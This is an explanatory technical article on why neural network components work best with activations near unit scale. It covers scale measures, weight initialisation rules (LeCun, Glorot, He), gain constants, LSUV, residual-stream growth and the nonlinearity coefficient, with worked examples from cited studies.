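# Why neural network components expect activations near unit scale, and what happens when the scale drifts with depth

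## Activation scale and how it is measured

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It works in many steps, each producing numbers, called activations or neuron values, that feed the next step. Activation scale is the typical size of these numbers, which may be around 0.01, 1 or 1,000.

The scale of a network's activations matters in practice because many standard components behave differently when their inputs get much larger or smaller, although in principle a designer could multiply every activation by ten at the end of one layer and divide by ten at the start of the next without changing the output. Activations also tend to grow or shrink from layer to layer, so they may not stay at a suitable scale even if they start at one.

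### Layers, weights and training

A layer is a group of neuron values that the network computes in parallel, and its width is the number of values it holds. Most layers come from one of two operations. A weight matrix, which is a table of adjustable numbers, turns the previous layer's values into weighted sums. An activation function then acts on each sum separately. ReLU, a very common one, replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive numbers unchanged, while tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. Without activation functions, a stack of weight matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and extra layers would add nothing. The word "activation" on its own refers to a number, not to the function.

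The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A loss function scores how wrong the network's output is, and the gradient gives, for every weight, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Gradient descent, the simplest training method, moves all the weights θ a small step downhill:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha \, \frac{dL}{d\theta}$$

Here L is the loss and α is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The basic method uses the same α for every weight in every layer.

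For a task with a fixed list of possible answers, the last layer holds one score per answer. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the correct answer receives. Together they give the softmax loss, where f[i] is the score of answer i and y is the correct answer:

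$$\ell(f, y) = \log\Big(\sum_i e^{f[i]}\Big) - f[y]$$

Language models train on the same loss, with one possible answer for each word or word fragment in their vocabulary.

### Two measures of scale

The notation for measuring scale comes from George Philipp's *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021), a book-length study of how to judge a network's design before training it. Write $f_l(x)[i]$ for the value of neuron i in layer l when the input is x, and $d_l$ for the width of the layer. The layer quadratic mean is the square root of the average squared neuron value for one input:

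$$\mathrm{LQM}_l(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d_l}\sum_{i} f_l(x)[i]^2}$$

Many papers call the same quantity the root mean square, or RMS. To describe a layer over a whole set of inputs, Philipp averages the squares over the inputs as well and takes the root at the end:

$$\mathrm{LSCALE}_l = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{LQM}_l(x)^2\big]}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ stands for the average over inputs. Suppose a layer has four neurons and the data consist of two inputs, A and B.

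| Input | Neuron values | Mean | Variance | Vector length | Quadratic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 5, 1, 1, 3 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 6 | 3 |

For input B, the squares are 25, 1, 1 and 9, which average 9, so the quadratic mean is 3. LSCALE is the square root of the average of the two inputs' mean squares, 1 and 9, which is √5, or about 2.24. That is a little more than 2, the plain average of the two quadratic means, because squaring gives the larger input more weight.

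A single LSCALE figure can hide large differences between inputs. A layer with a quadratic mean of 0.1 on one input and 1.41 on another has an LSCALE of almost exactly one, though it isn't at unit scale on either input. Philipp therefore tracks the spread separately, as the standard deviation of the layer's vector length across inputs divided by its average. In the table the lengths are 2 and 6, so the standard deviation is 2, the average is 4, and the spread is 0.5. He treats a large spread and a wrong overall scale as different faults that can occur independently.

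Vector length, the square root of the summed squares, is a less suitable measure of activation scale because it grows with width. Copying each of the four neurons 1,024 times gives a layer of 4,096 neurons and raises the lengths from 2 and 6 to 64 and 192, while the quadratic means stay at 1 and 3. The next activation function acts on each neuron separately, so its outputs also keep the same values. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) makes the same correction for width when it defines the RMS norm of a vector as its length divided by the square root of its width.

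Gradients are an exception. Philipp trained small networks on data whose input features he had duplicated many times, and he lowered the first layer's learning rate to compensate. The error and the length of the gradient with respect to the input barely changed, but the quadratic mean of that gradient fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of copies. He concludes that the natural measure is the quadratic mean for values in the forward pass and length for gradients in the backward pass.

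Variance is the other obvious candidate, but it leaves out the mean. A layer whose four values are all 3 has a variance of zero and a quadratic mean of 3. The mean square equals the variance plus the square of the mean, which for input B is 2.75 + 6.25 = 9. The distinction matters for reading the literature because much of it reports variances. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), for instance, follows the variance of a network's values through depth and training. When the mean is close to zero, the quadratic mean is approximately the square root of the variance, so a variance of 100 corresponds to a quadratic mean of only about 10.

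Squared LSCALE can also be split into two parts, the average of the neurons' squared means across inputs and the average of their variances. The first neuron in the table takes the values 1 and 5, so it has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4. Over all four neurons, the squared means average 3 and the variances average 2, which add up to the squared LSCALE of 5. More than half of this layer's squared LSCALE therefore comes from constant offsets, which carry no information about the input. Even a layer with an LSCALE of exactly one can consist almost entirely of such offsets, which Philipp calls neuron bias and measures separately.

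### The claim that standard parts work best near one

Philipp says that a network has scale stability if the overall magnitude of neuron values is not excessively large or small at any layer. He coined the term because many earlier papers had relied on the idea without a settled name or an explicit definition. His definition covers only the magnitude in each layer, not how it arose. In practice, the magnitude usually becomes too large or too small gradually, because a modest factor repeated at every layer compounds exponentially.

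One reason to want scale stability is plain arithmetic: computers store numbers in formats with a limited range, and values that keep growing or shrinking eventually leave it. Philipp's central claim goes further. The common building blocks of deep learning, he argues, are designed to work best when layer quadratic means lie around one, whether or not their designers ever made that explicit. He gives three examples:

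- activation functions
- the softmax loss
- the use of one learning rate for all layers

His practical guideline is therefore to keep LSCALE near one at every layer. He doesn't insist on a particular measure, and thinks there is probably no single correct one.

His two large collections of trained networks offer little evidence either way, because he deliberately kept the scale near one to study other things. The direct evidence comes from smaller side experiments on five-layer networks. All of this work concerns fully-connected networks and convolutional networks (mostly used for images), not language models.

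Philipp holds that scale stability becomes irrelevant only once a designer understands how magnitude affects every part of the system and sets the parts and learning rates accordingly. A network whose values are around 1,000 is therefore not defective for that reason alone, but it is likely to work badly if its builder uses off-the-shelf parts and settings.

Research on very wide networks has produced a similar requirement. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) requires the RMS of every hidden layer, meaning every layer between input and output, to be Θ(1), which means that it stays between two fixed positive bounds as the width grows. The change in the layer's values after one training step must also be Θ(1). This condition is looser than Philipp's guideline about the RMS itself, since it would allow a value of 30 at every width, but stricter in that it also covers how much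 the values change during training.

### The residual stream and relative size

In the networks described so far, each layer's output replaces the previous layer's. Most modern networks, including the transformers behind current language models, instead add each block's output to a running sum. A transformer keeps one such sum, a list of numbers, for each token (a word or word fragment). Researchers call this sum the residual stream, a term associated with Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A branch is a computation whose output is added to the stream. Transformers alternate between attention branches, which bring in information from other tokens, and feed-forward branches, which process each token by itself.

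Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which rescale each token's values to a standard size. Designers have put them in three different places. Kim and colleagues write the options as follows, where x is the stream, F is the branch and N is normalisation.

| Placement | New value of the stream | What gets normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | N(x + F(x)) | The stream, after each addition |
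| Pre-norm | x + F(N(x)) | The branch's input |
| Peri-norm | x + N(F(N(x))) | The branch's input and its output |

Early transformers used post-norm. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes pre-norm as a prevalent choice in modern transformers and lists Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 among the models with peri-norm. Kim and colleagues recently coined the "peri" label, from the Greek for "around", for an arrangement that several developers had already adopted without much explanation.

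In pre-norm and peri-norm networks, nothing resets the scale of the residual stream between blocks, so two sizes matter. The absolute scale of the stream is its quadratic mean, as for any other layer. The relative update size of a branch is the quadratic mean of its output divided by that of the stream it joins. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) use this ratio in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* to measure how much each part of a language model contributes. They compute it from vector lengths, which gives the same result because the branch output and the stream have the same width.

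If a pre-norm network's stream starts with a quadratic mean of 1, and every branch produces an output with a quadratic mean of 1 that is uncorrelated with the stream, the mean squares approximately add. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) uses the same approximation for networks with fresh random weights. The stream's quadratic mean is then √n when the nth branch adds its output, so the relative update size is 1/√n, which is 1 for the first branch, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. Measuring only the branches would not reveal this decline, because their normalised inputs and their outputs all stay at unit scale.

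If we multiply the initial stream and all the branch outputs by 1,000, the relative update sizes are still 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The normalisation in front of each branch removes the factor, so the branches receive the same inputs as before. But the absolute scale is 1,000 times larger, so the stream's values now lie in the thousands.

Real branches are rarely uncorrelated with the stream, and the general rule has one more term. If the stream has quadratic mean r, the branch output has quadratic mean b, and c is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, then

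$$r_{\text{new}}^2 = r^2 + b^2 + 2\,c\,r\,b$$

With r = 2 and b = 1, an uncorrelated output (c = 0) raises the stream's scale to 2.24, and one that points in the same direction (c = 1) raises it to 3. An output that partly cancels the stream (c = −0.5) shrinks it to 1.73, so the stream tends to grow but does not always. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that this tendency is built into the design, because the stream grows whenever updates are uncorrelated with it or reinforce it, and only updates that cancel enough of it prevent growth.

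## How initial weights set the scale of each layer

In a network without residual connections, each layer's scale is the previous layer's scale multiplied by some factor. At the start of training, that factor depends on the activation function and the size of the random weights. The designer chooses both and can therefore calculate each layer's initial scale in advance.

### One layer

Each weighted sum in a new layer has one term for every value in the previous layer:

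$$z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n$$

The number n of values that go into each sum is the fan-in. Suppose the designer draws every weight independently from a distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2$. Squaring the sum gives terms such as $w_1^2 x_1^2$ and cross terms such as $2 w_1 w_2 x_1 x_2$. Over many random draws the cross terms average to zero and each $w_i^2$ averages to $\sigma_w^2$. With q for the mean square of the input values, this leaves

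$$\mathbb{E}[z^2] = \sigma_w^2 \sum_i x_i^2 = n\,\sigma_w^2\,q$$

Input B in the earlier table had four neurons and a mean square of 9. With a weight variance of 1/4, the expected mean square of the new layer is also 9. With a weight variance of 1, it is 36, and the quadratic mean doubles from 3 to 6.

This average is over random draws of the weights, for a fixed input. A single draw can deviate from it, but a wide layer computes many sums with independent weights, so its actual mean square is usually close to the expected one. The same formula applies to convolutional layers, where the fan-in is the number of input channels times the number of positions in the kernel (the small window of weights that slides over the image). For example, a 3×3 kernel over 64 channels has a fan-in of 576.

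Next comes the activation function. If the weights come from a symmetric distribution, z is as likely to be positive as negative, and its positive and negative values are equally large on average. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which removes half of the total of the squares. The full step from one layer to the next is therefore

$$q_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, n\,\sigma_w^2\, q$$

ReLU halves the mean square but not the variance. Defazio and Bottou (2019) give this as their reason for calculating with mean squares throughout *Beyond Folklore*. If z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the ReLU output has a mean of 0.40, a mean square of 0.5 and a variance of 0.34. The scale of the next weighted sum depends on the mean square, which includes the effect of the nonzero mean, so a calculation that tracked only the variance would get the next layer's scale wrong.

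The mean square stays constant when $n\sigma_w^2 = 2$, so the weight variance should be 2/n. Kaiming He and colleagues proposed this rule in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015). Mishkin and Matas found some experimental support for the constant in *All You Need Is a Good Init* (2015). They initialized ReLU networks with matrices that preserve scale on their own, then multiplied these weights by a range of factors. The best factor was around 1.4, close to the theoretical √2.

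### Small errors compound

Hanin and Rolnick (2018), in *How to Start Training*, proved an exact version of the rule for ReLU networks. If the weight variance is κ times 2/n in every layer and the biases (constants added to each sum) are zero, the expected mean square after d layers is $\kappa^d$ times that of the input. The quadratic mean changes by roughly √κ per layer. Over 50 layers, this leads to very different scales:

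| Weight variance | Gain per layer | Quadratic mean after 50 layers, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 0.71 | 0.00000003 |
| 2/n, less about 10% | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| 2/n | 1 | 1 |
| 2/n, plus about 10% | 1.05 | 11 |
| 4/n | 1.41 | 34,000,000 |

The top row shows the effect of using ReLU with weights meant for a linear layer. The mean square halves 50 times, so the root mean square shrinks by a factor of 2²⁵, to about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

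Such errors occur in standard software. Hanin and Rolnick found that Keras's "He normal" option at the time redrew any weight more than two standard deviations from zero. This lowers the variance to about 77% of its intended value, so the gain falls to 0.88 per layer and the quadratic mean is about 0.0016 after 50 layers. Of Keras's built-in initialisers, only "He uniform" had exactly the right variance for ReLU. Uniform weights can also be scaled wrongly. Philipp points out that a uniform distribution with standard deviation σ has to extend from −√3σ to √3σ, so a range from −σ to σ gives only a third of the intended variance.

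To test whether the drift affects learning, Hanin and Rolnick trained fully-connected ReLU networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They counted how many passes through the data each network needed to reach 20% accuracy, about twice what guessing would achieve. Networks with a weight variance of 2/n reached this accuracy quickly at every depth. With other variances, training became slower or failed to start as depth increased. With a variance of 2/n, a 100-layer network started learning faster than a 10-layer one, but this comparison favours the deeper network because it was also wider, as each network's width equalled its depth.

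All the networks used a learning rate of 0.01. Hanin and Rolnick note that adjusting the rate according to depth could compensate for the drift, but that choosing the right weight variance is much simpler. Their experiment therefore shows that a wrong scale does harm at a standard learning rate, though a different rate might prevent it.

### The LeCun, Glorot and He rules

Three commonly used rules for the weight variance differ in how they handle the activation function and changes in width. In the table, fan-out is the number of sums that each input value contributes to, which in a fully-connected layer is the width of the new layer.

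| Rule | Weight variance | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1/fan-in | Preserves the mean square through the weight matrix |
| Glorot | 2/(fan-in + fan-out) | Compromise between preserving values and preserving gradients |
| He | 2/fan-in | LeCun's variance, doubled to make up for ReLU |

LeCun's rule is the oldest of the three. Philipp dates it to 1989 at the latest, and Defazio and Bottou cite similar scaling in a speech recognition system from 1988. LeCun's rule is often called "Xavier initialisation", after Xavier Glorot, which is confusing because Glorot argued for a different rule.

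Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, also considered the backward pass, in which gradients are passed from the output towards the input. They treated the activation function as approximately linear with a slope of one, which is reasonable for tanh near zero. Each gradient value passed back through a layer is a weighted sum over that layer's neurons, so the number of terms is the fan-out. By the same calculation as before, preserving the quadratic mean of the gradient requires a weight variance of 1/fan-out. No single variance can meet both conditions when the fan-in and fan-out differ, so Glorot and Bengio used one divided by their average. They reported substantially faster training with this rule.

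Philipp objects that there was nothing to compromise over. Under LeCun's rule the length of the gradient is already preserved on average, and only its quadratic mean changes, because the same length is spread over a different number of values. As his experiment with duplicated input features showed, that quantity can change with width without affecting the error. Averaging the widths protects a number that does not matter, at the expense of the forward scale, which does. Glorot's rule multiplies the quadratic mean of the values by

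$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,n_{\text{in}}}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}}$$

For a layer that narrows from 1,000 neurons to 10, this factor is √(2000/1010), or 1.41. For one that widens from 10 to 1,000, it is √(20/1010), or 0.14. Philipp considers this scaling especially harmful for tanh, which is almost linear for small inputs and strongly curved for large ones. He warns of arbitrarily large effects in both directions, but for a single layer the formula supports this only when the layer widens, because the factor cannot exceed √2 however sharply the layer narrows.

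He et al. allow division by either fan-in or fan-out, since both work for ReLU. Defazio and Bottou recommend the geometric mean of the two, √(fan-in × fan-out). The next table compares all four denominators, with the numerator adjusted to offset the effect of the activation function. Each entry is the factor by which the quadratic mean changes.

| Denominator | 1,000 → 10 | 10 → 1,000 | Both in succession |
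|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-in | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average (Glorot) | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Geometric mean | 3.16 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Fan-out | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

With fan-out or the geometric mean, the scale moves away from one in the narrow layer and returns to one when the network goes back to its original width, because the factors cancel. Under Glorot's rule the factors don't cancel, so the scale shrinks with each bottleneck.

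Defazio and Bottou tested the four versions on 26 classification datasets, using a small ReLU network with inner layers of 384 and 64 neurons. They tried 14 learning rates for each combination and compared the training loss after five passes through the data. The ordinary average was the worst choice on 14 datasets and the best on three. This fits Philipp's criticism, but it doesn't show that fan-in is ideal. The geometric mean had the lowest normalised loss overall, 0.81 against 0.84 for fan-in, and was never the worst. Fan-out was the best choice most often, on 12 datasets, but networks that used it failed to learn on some others.

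Defazio and Bottou argue for the geometric mean because they have a different goal. They want one gradient step to change the weights of every layer by a similar proportion, and they accept some variation in forward scale to get it. They add that a designer can choose the initial weights for this purpose and correct the scale of the values with a fixed multiplier elsewhere in the layer.

### Constants for other activation functions

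ReLU needs twice the weight variance of a linear layer, and other functions need other corrections. Software libraries record these as a "gain" for each function. The word is awkward here, since it refers to a correction applied to the weights and not to the factor by which a layer multiplies its input's scale. Calling the correction g, the designer sets the standard deviation of the weights to g/√n. To keep the quadratic mean of the weighted sums at some value s, the correction has to satisfy

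$$g^2 = \frac{s^2}{\mathbb{E}[f(z)^2]}$$

Here f is the activation function and z is normally distributed with mean zero and quadratic mean s. *VI3NR* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ben-Shabat and colleagues, 2025) introduced the formula. It uses the normal distribution because a sum of many independent random terms is approximately normal.

For ReLU, the denominator is always s²/2, so g² is 2 at every scale. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope a instead of setting them to zero, has g² = 2/(1 + a²). The scale s cancels in both cases because both functions are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. For most other functions, s does not cancel, so g depends on it.

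The documentation for *torch.nn.init* (2019) in PyTorch, a widely used library, nevertheless lists one constant per activation function. In the current version, these are √2 for ReLU, 5/3 for tanh and 1 for the sigmoid, which maps every number to between 0 and 1. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues calculated the constants that the formula requires. The table shows the squares of all the constants.

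| Function | PyTorch's g² | Required g² at s = 1 | Required g² at another scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 2 | 2 at every s |
| tanh | 2.78 | 2.54 | 1.02 at s = 0.1 |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 3.41 | 104 at s = 6.8 |

The tanh constant is thus roughly right for inputs at unit scale and wrong by a factor of almost three for inputs ten times smaller. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues complain that users of such constants often don't learn that the values hold only if the first layer's sums have the assumed variance. The right constant for the SiLU function, x times the sigmoid of x, also depends on the scale of the input. Near zero, SiLU is almost exactly x/2, so g should be 2, while for very large inputs it behaves like ReLU and g should be √2. PyTorch lists no value for SiLU, and a user who asked for one in the forum thread *Initialization gain for SiLU activation* was advised to use ReLU's,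 look in the literature or experiment.

The effect of a mismatch depends on the activation function. With tanh, the mismatch largely corrects itself. If g² is 2.54 and the inputs have a quadratic mean of 0.1, the next layer's sums have a quadratic mean of about 0.16, and the scale keeps rising through later layers until it settles at one. Philipp found that, in general, the scale in tanh networks becomes stable when g is somewhat above 1, decays exponentially when g is below 1, and decays slowly when g is exactly 1.

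Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues saw this slow decay in a test with 100 layers of 1,000 neurons. They compared the variance of the last layer's sums with the starting variance of one, using an error measure that runs up to 100. For tanh, the error was 99.0 with LeCun's variance, 7.8 with PyTorch's constant, and 2.1 with their own. The error of 99.0 corresponds to a final quadratic mean of about 0.07, which is far larger than the value of about 10⁻¹⁵ that LeCun's variance would leave in a ReLU network.

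Polynomial activation functions can amplify a mismatch. For f(x) = x², the formula gives g² = 1/3 at unit scale, and with that constant each layer squares the quadratic mean. A network that starts at exactly 1 stays there, but a start at 1.1 grows to 21 after five layers, and a start at 0.9 shrinks to 0.03. In *Polynomial, Trigonometric, and Tropical Activations*, Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim (2025) derive constants for trainable functions of this kind and state the input each one assumes. The constants for polynomials assume normally distributed inputs with variance one. Those for sums of sines and cosines assume inputs spread evenly between −π and π, which have a quadratic mean of about 1.8. For a polynomial of degree three with their starting coefficients, g² is 0.4. They used this kind of initialisation to train GPT-2, a language model, and ConvNeXt, an image classifier, although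 polynomial activations had a reputation for making values explode or vanish.

The results of Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues are also evidence against treating 1 as the correct scale for every function. With s = 1, their constant kept the forward scale of the 100-layer tanh network almost steady, but the error in the gradient's variance reached the maximum of 100. When they chose s = 0.1 to balance the two directions, the forward error rose to 8.8 and the backward error fell to 21.1.

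The paper is mainly about networks that store a single image, sound or shape as a function of position. Some of these use a narrow bell curve as the activation function. For a curve with a width of 0.05, the best scale for reconstructing images was 0.15, and the He rule, which produced a scale of 0.41, did very badly. Widening the curve to 0.20 made the He rule work about as well as the paper's own method. The formula for this function depends only on the ratio between the curve's width and the scale of its inputs, so a designer can adjust either one.

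### Measuring the scale instead of calculating it

Formulas become harder to derive when a network contains other operations, such as max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region of an image. In 2015 Mishkin and Matas proposed to measure the scale directly, in a method they named layer-sequential unit-variance initialisation, or LSUV:

1. Fill each weight matrix with perpendicular vectors of length one (an orthonormal matrix).
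2. Pass a small batch of real data through the network as far as the first layer, and measure the variance of that layer's output.
3. Divide the layer's weights by the square root of the measured variance, and repeat until the variance is close to one.
4. Move on to the next layer.

Each layer needed one to five rounds. Mishkin and Matas compared LSUV with the standard rules in a 17-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With ReLU, accuracy was 92.1% for LSUV, 90.9% for the He rule and 90.6% for Glorot's. With tanh, Glorot's rule was slightly better than LSUV, and with the sigmoid no method worked. Most of LSUV's advantage with ReLU came from the orthonormal matrices, which reached 91.7% without rescaling. The measuring step mattered more in a simple residual version of the network, where only LSUV trained with every activation function except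 the sigmoid.

On the much larger ImageNet dataset, LSUV raised GoogLeNet's final accuracy from 67.2% to 68.0% but lowered CaffeNet's by 1.3 percentage points, even though CaffeNet began learning sooner. Mishkin and Matas had no explanation for this. They described LSUV as batch normalisation applied only to the first batch, and did not claim that it could always replace full batch normalisation, which rescales values throughout training. LSUV is of historical interest because it set unit scale by measurement, for any kind of layer, when the available formulas covered only a few kinds.

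### When the average scale is right but layers still vary

The variance of the initial weights controls the average activation scale over many random draws, but each network is trained from only one draw. Hanin and Rolnick therefore distinguish two failure modes. In the first, the average scale grows or shrinks exponentially with depth, which a weight variance of 2/fan-in prevents in ReLU networks. In the second, the scale varies greatly between the layers of a single network even though the average over draws is correct. This happens when the network is too narrow for its depth, so changing the weight variance does not fix it.

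With normally distributed weights and the He rule, each ReLU layer multiplies the mean square by a random factor with an average of 1 and a variance of 5/n. The factor is typically within about 7% of 1 at a width of 1,000, and within about 58% at a width of 15. These factors multiply across layers. After 50 layers of width 1,000, the expected square of the mean square is (1 + 5/1000)⁵⁰, or 1.3, compared with 1 if there were no randomness. At width 15 it is about 1.8 million. The average mean square is still exactly 1, but most draws of the weights give a value far below 1, while a few give an enormous one.

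Hanin and Rolnick proved that this variation grows exponentially with the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths, 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …. When all layers have the same width, the sum is roughly depth divided by width, so a network made twice as deep should also be made about twice as wide to keep the variation the same. For a fixed number of neurons, the sum is smallest when the layers have equal widths.

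Hanin and Rolnick tested this prediction with five families of narrow networks on MNIST. In three of them, half the layers had 30 neurons and half had 10, in different orders. The fourth had 15 neurons in every layer. These four families have the same sum of reciprocal widths at a given depth, because 1/30 + 1/10 equals 1/15 + 1/15, and they needed a similar number of passes through the data to start learning. The fifth family had 20 neurons per layer, which gives a smaller sum, and it started learning sooner at every depth. This is good evidence that the sum of reciprocals predicts early training. It is less certain why the variation does harm. Hanin and Rolnick conjecture that layers with tiny inputs barely change from their random starting weights, while layers with huge inputs get updates so large that they effectively randomize the weights again.

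Residual networks behave differently in both respects. Hanin and Rolnick studied residual ReLU networks without normalisation, where each branch's output grows in proportion to the stream. If each output were as large as the stream and uncorrelated with it, every addition would double the mean square, and 50 additions would multiply the root mean square by 2²⁵. With the normalised branches described earlier, 50 additions multiply it by only about seven. Multiplying each branch's output by a small constant prevents the explosion, provided the sum of the constants stays bounded as branches are added. If each branch is also well behaved on its own, the erratic variation between layers cannot occur either, even in a narrow network.

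## Why activation functions work best on inputs near one

Most activation functions bend at a fixed place on the number line. For example, almost all of tanh's bending occurs between about −2 and 2. The initial weights set the typical size of the function's inputs, and so determine which part of the curve the network uses.

### From a straight line to a step

The table gives the value of five functions at six inputs, with the slope in brackets. Softplus is log(1 + eˣ), and SiLU, also called Swish, is x times the sigmoid of x.

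| Function | −10 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | −1.00 (0.00) | −0.76 (0.42) | −0.10 (0.99) | 0.10 (0.99) | 0.76 (0.42) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| Sigmoid | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.27 (0.20) | 0.48 (0.25) | 0.52 (0.25) | 0.73 (0.20) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| Softplus | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.31 (0.27) | 0.64 (0.48) | 0.74 (0.52) | 1.31 (0.73) | 10.00 (1.00) |
| Swish | 0.00 (0.00) | −0.27 (0.07) | −0.05 (0.45) | 0.05 (0.55) | 0.73 (0.93) | 10.00 (1.00) |
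| ReLU | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0.1 (1) | 1 (1) | 10 (1) |

For inputs around 0.1, the four smooth functions are close to straight lines. Tanh is approximately x, the sigmoid 0.5 + x/4, softplus 0.69 + x/2 and Swish x/2. Philipp calls this pseudo-linearity. It wastes depth because the layer behaves almost as if it had no activation function. The sigmoid and softplus also add a large constant. If the sigmoid's inputs have a quadratic mean of 0.1, its outputs vary by only about 0.025 around 0.5, so the constant makes up more than 99% of their mean square.

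When inputs are around 10 in size, tanh and the sigmoid act almost like step functions. If the inputs are normally distributed around zero with a root mean square of 10, about three-quarters of them lie more than 3 from zero, where the slope of tanh is below 0.01. Tanh maps inputs of 5 and 10 to 1.00, so the output shows the sign of the input but almost nothing about its size. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the slope, so the gradient almost disappears. This flattening is called saturation.

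Softplus and Swish do not saturate for positive inputs. At large scales they behave like ReLU, which is a milder change than saturation because ReLU works well as an activation function. But Philipp points out that designers meant softplus and Swish to be smooth versions of ReLU, and tanh and the sigmoid to be continuous versions of a step function. All four lose their smoothness when inputs are very large and become nearly linear when inputs are very small.

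### The nonlinearity coefficient

Philipp and Jaime Carbonell introduced a measure of this effect in 2018, the nonlinearity coefficient or NLC. It rests on the fact that a linear function has the same slope everywhere. For a function f and inputs x from some dataset, the definition is

$$\mathrm{NLC} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(J(x)\,\mathrm{Cov}_x\,J(x)^{T}\big)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathrm{Cov}_f)}}$$

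J(x) is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input, Cov_x and Cov_f are the covariance matrices of the inputs and outputs, and Tr sums the diagonal of a matrix, which here gives a total variance. The numerator is how much the outputs would vary over the whole dataset if the function were replaced by its tangent at one input, averaged over all inputs. The denominator is how much the outputs actually vary. A linear function is its own tangent, so the ratio is one. Philipp proved that for normally distributed inputs the coefficient is never below one, and equals one only if the function is linear.

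For a single activation function whose inputs z are normally distributed with mean zero and quadratic mean s, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{NLC} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2\;\mathbb{E}[f'(z)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}[f(z)]}}$$

For tanh at s = 10, the slope is nearly zero for most inputs and close to one for a few, and its mean square is 0.053. Multiplying this by the input variance of 100, the tangent approximation gives an output variance of 5.3. The actual variance is only 0.92, because tanh outputs stay between −1 and 1. The ratio of the two variances is 5.8, and its square root is 2.40. At s = 1, the approximate variance is 0.464 and the actual one is 0.394, so the square root of their ratio is only 1.085.

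| Function | s = 0.1 | s = 1 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1.0001 | 1.085 | 2.40 |
| Sigmoid | 1.0000 | 1.017 | 1.77 |
| Softplus | 1.001 | 1.04 | 1.17 |
| Swish | 1.002 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| ReLU | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

As the scale increases further, the coefficients of softplus and Swish stay close to ReLU's 1.21, while those of tanh and the sigmoid keep growing in proportion to the square root of the scale.

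These differences look small for one layer, but they multiply. Philipp shows that in a wide network with random weights and no residual connections, the coefficient of the whole network is approximately the product of the coefficients of its activation functions. The weight matrices are linear and contribute a factor of one. Before training, this prediction closely matched the coefficients he measured in most of his fully-connected networks. For ten tanh layers the products are:

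| Scale of the inputs to each tanh layer | Coefficient after ten layers |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0006 |
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 6,400 |

The first network is practically a linear model. The last is so sensitive that randomly changing the input by about 1/6,400 of its normal variation can produce an unrelated output.

### Which coefficients work

Philipp recommends a coefficient between 1 and 5 for a whole network, measured before training. He trained 750 fully-connected networks on three datasets and 552 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, trying at least 20 learning rates for each. The networks with the lowest test errors had initial coefficients roughly in the recommended range, though many others in that range did badly for other reasons. With one exception, networks with a coefficient above about 100,000 did no better than guessing. The correlation between the coefficient and test error was between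 0.54 and 0.67, but Philipp warns that these figures depend on which networks he chose to generate.

Too much nonlinearity seems to harm generalisation more than fitting. Some fully-connected networks with a very high nonlinearity coefficient (NLC) reached almost zero training error once Philipp tuned the learning rate exhaustively and switched to 64-bit arithmetic. But when he added random noise to the inputs of trained networks, the error jumped once the noise reached about 1/NLC of the inputs' own variation. At an NLC of 1,000 that is 0.1%, which would be invisible in a photograph and shouldn't change its label. At the other extreme, many convolutional networks with an NLC close to 1 fitted even their training data poorly.

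A correlation across different designs could have other causes, so Philipp also changed the activation functions of 40 convolutional networks directly. He made them more or less linear in 11 steps, shifting and rescaling them at each step to keep the mean at zero and the scale at one. Test error was usually lowest at an intermediate coefficient, and the best setting reduced it by an average of 14 percentage points from the original function. This is good evidence that the degree of nonlinearity matters, but some of the largest gains came from removing constant offsets, and networks that already worked well did not improve.

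None of these experiments varied the scale itself, so the argument for unit scale is indirect. The formula shows that scale changes the coefficient, and the experiments support the claim that the coefficient affects test error in fully-connected and convolutional networks.

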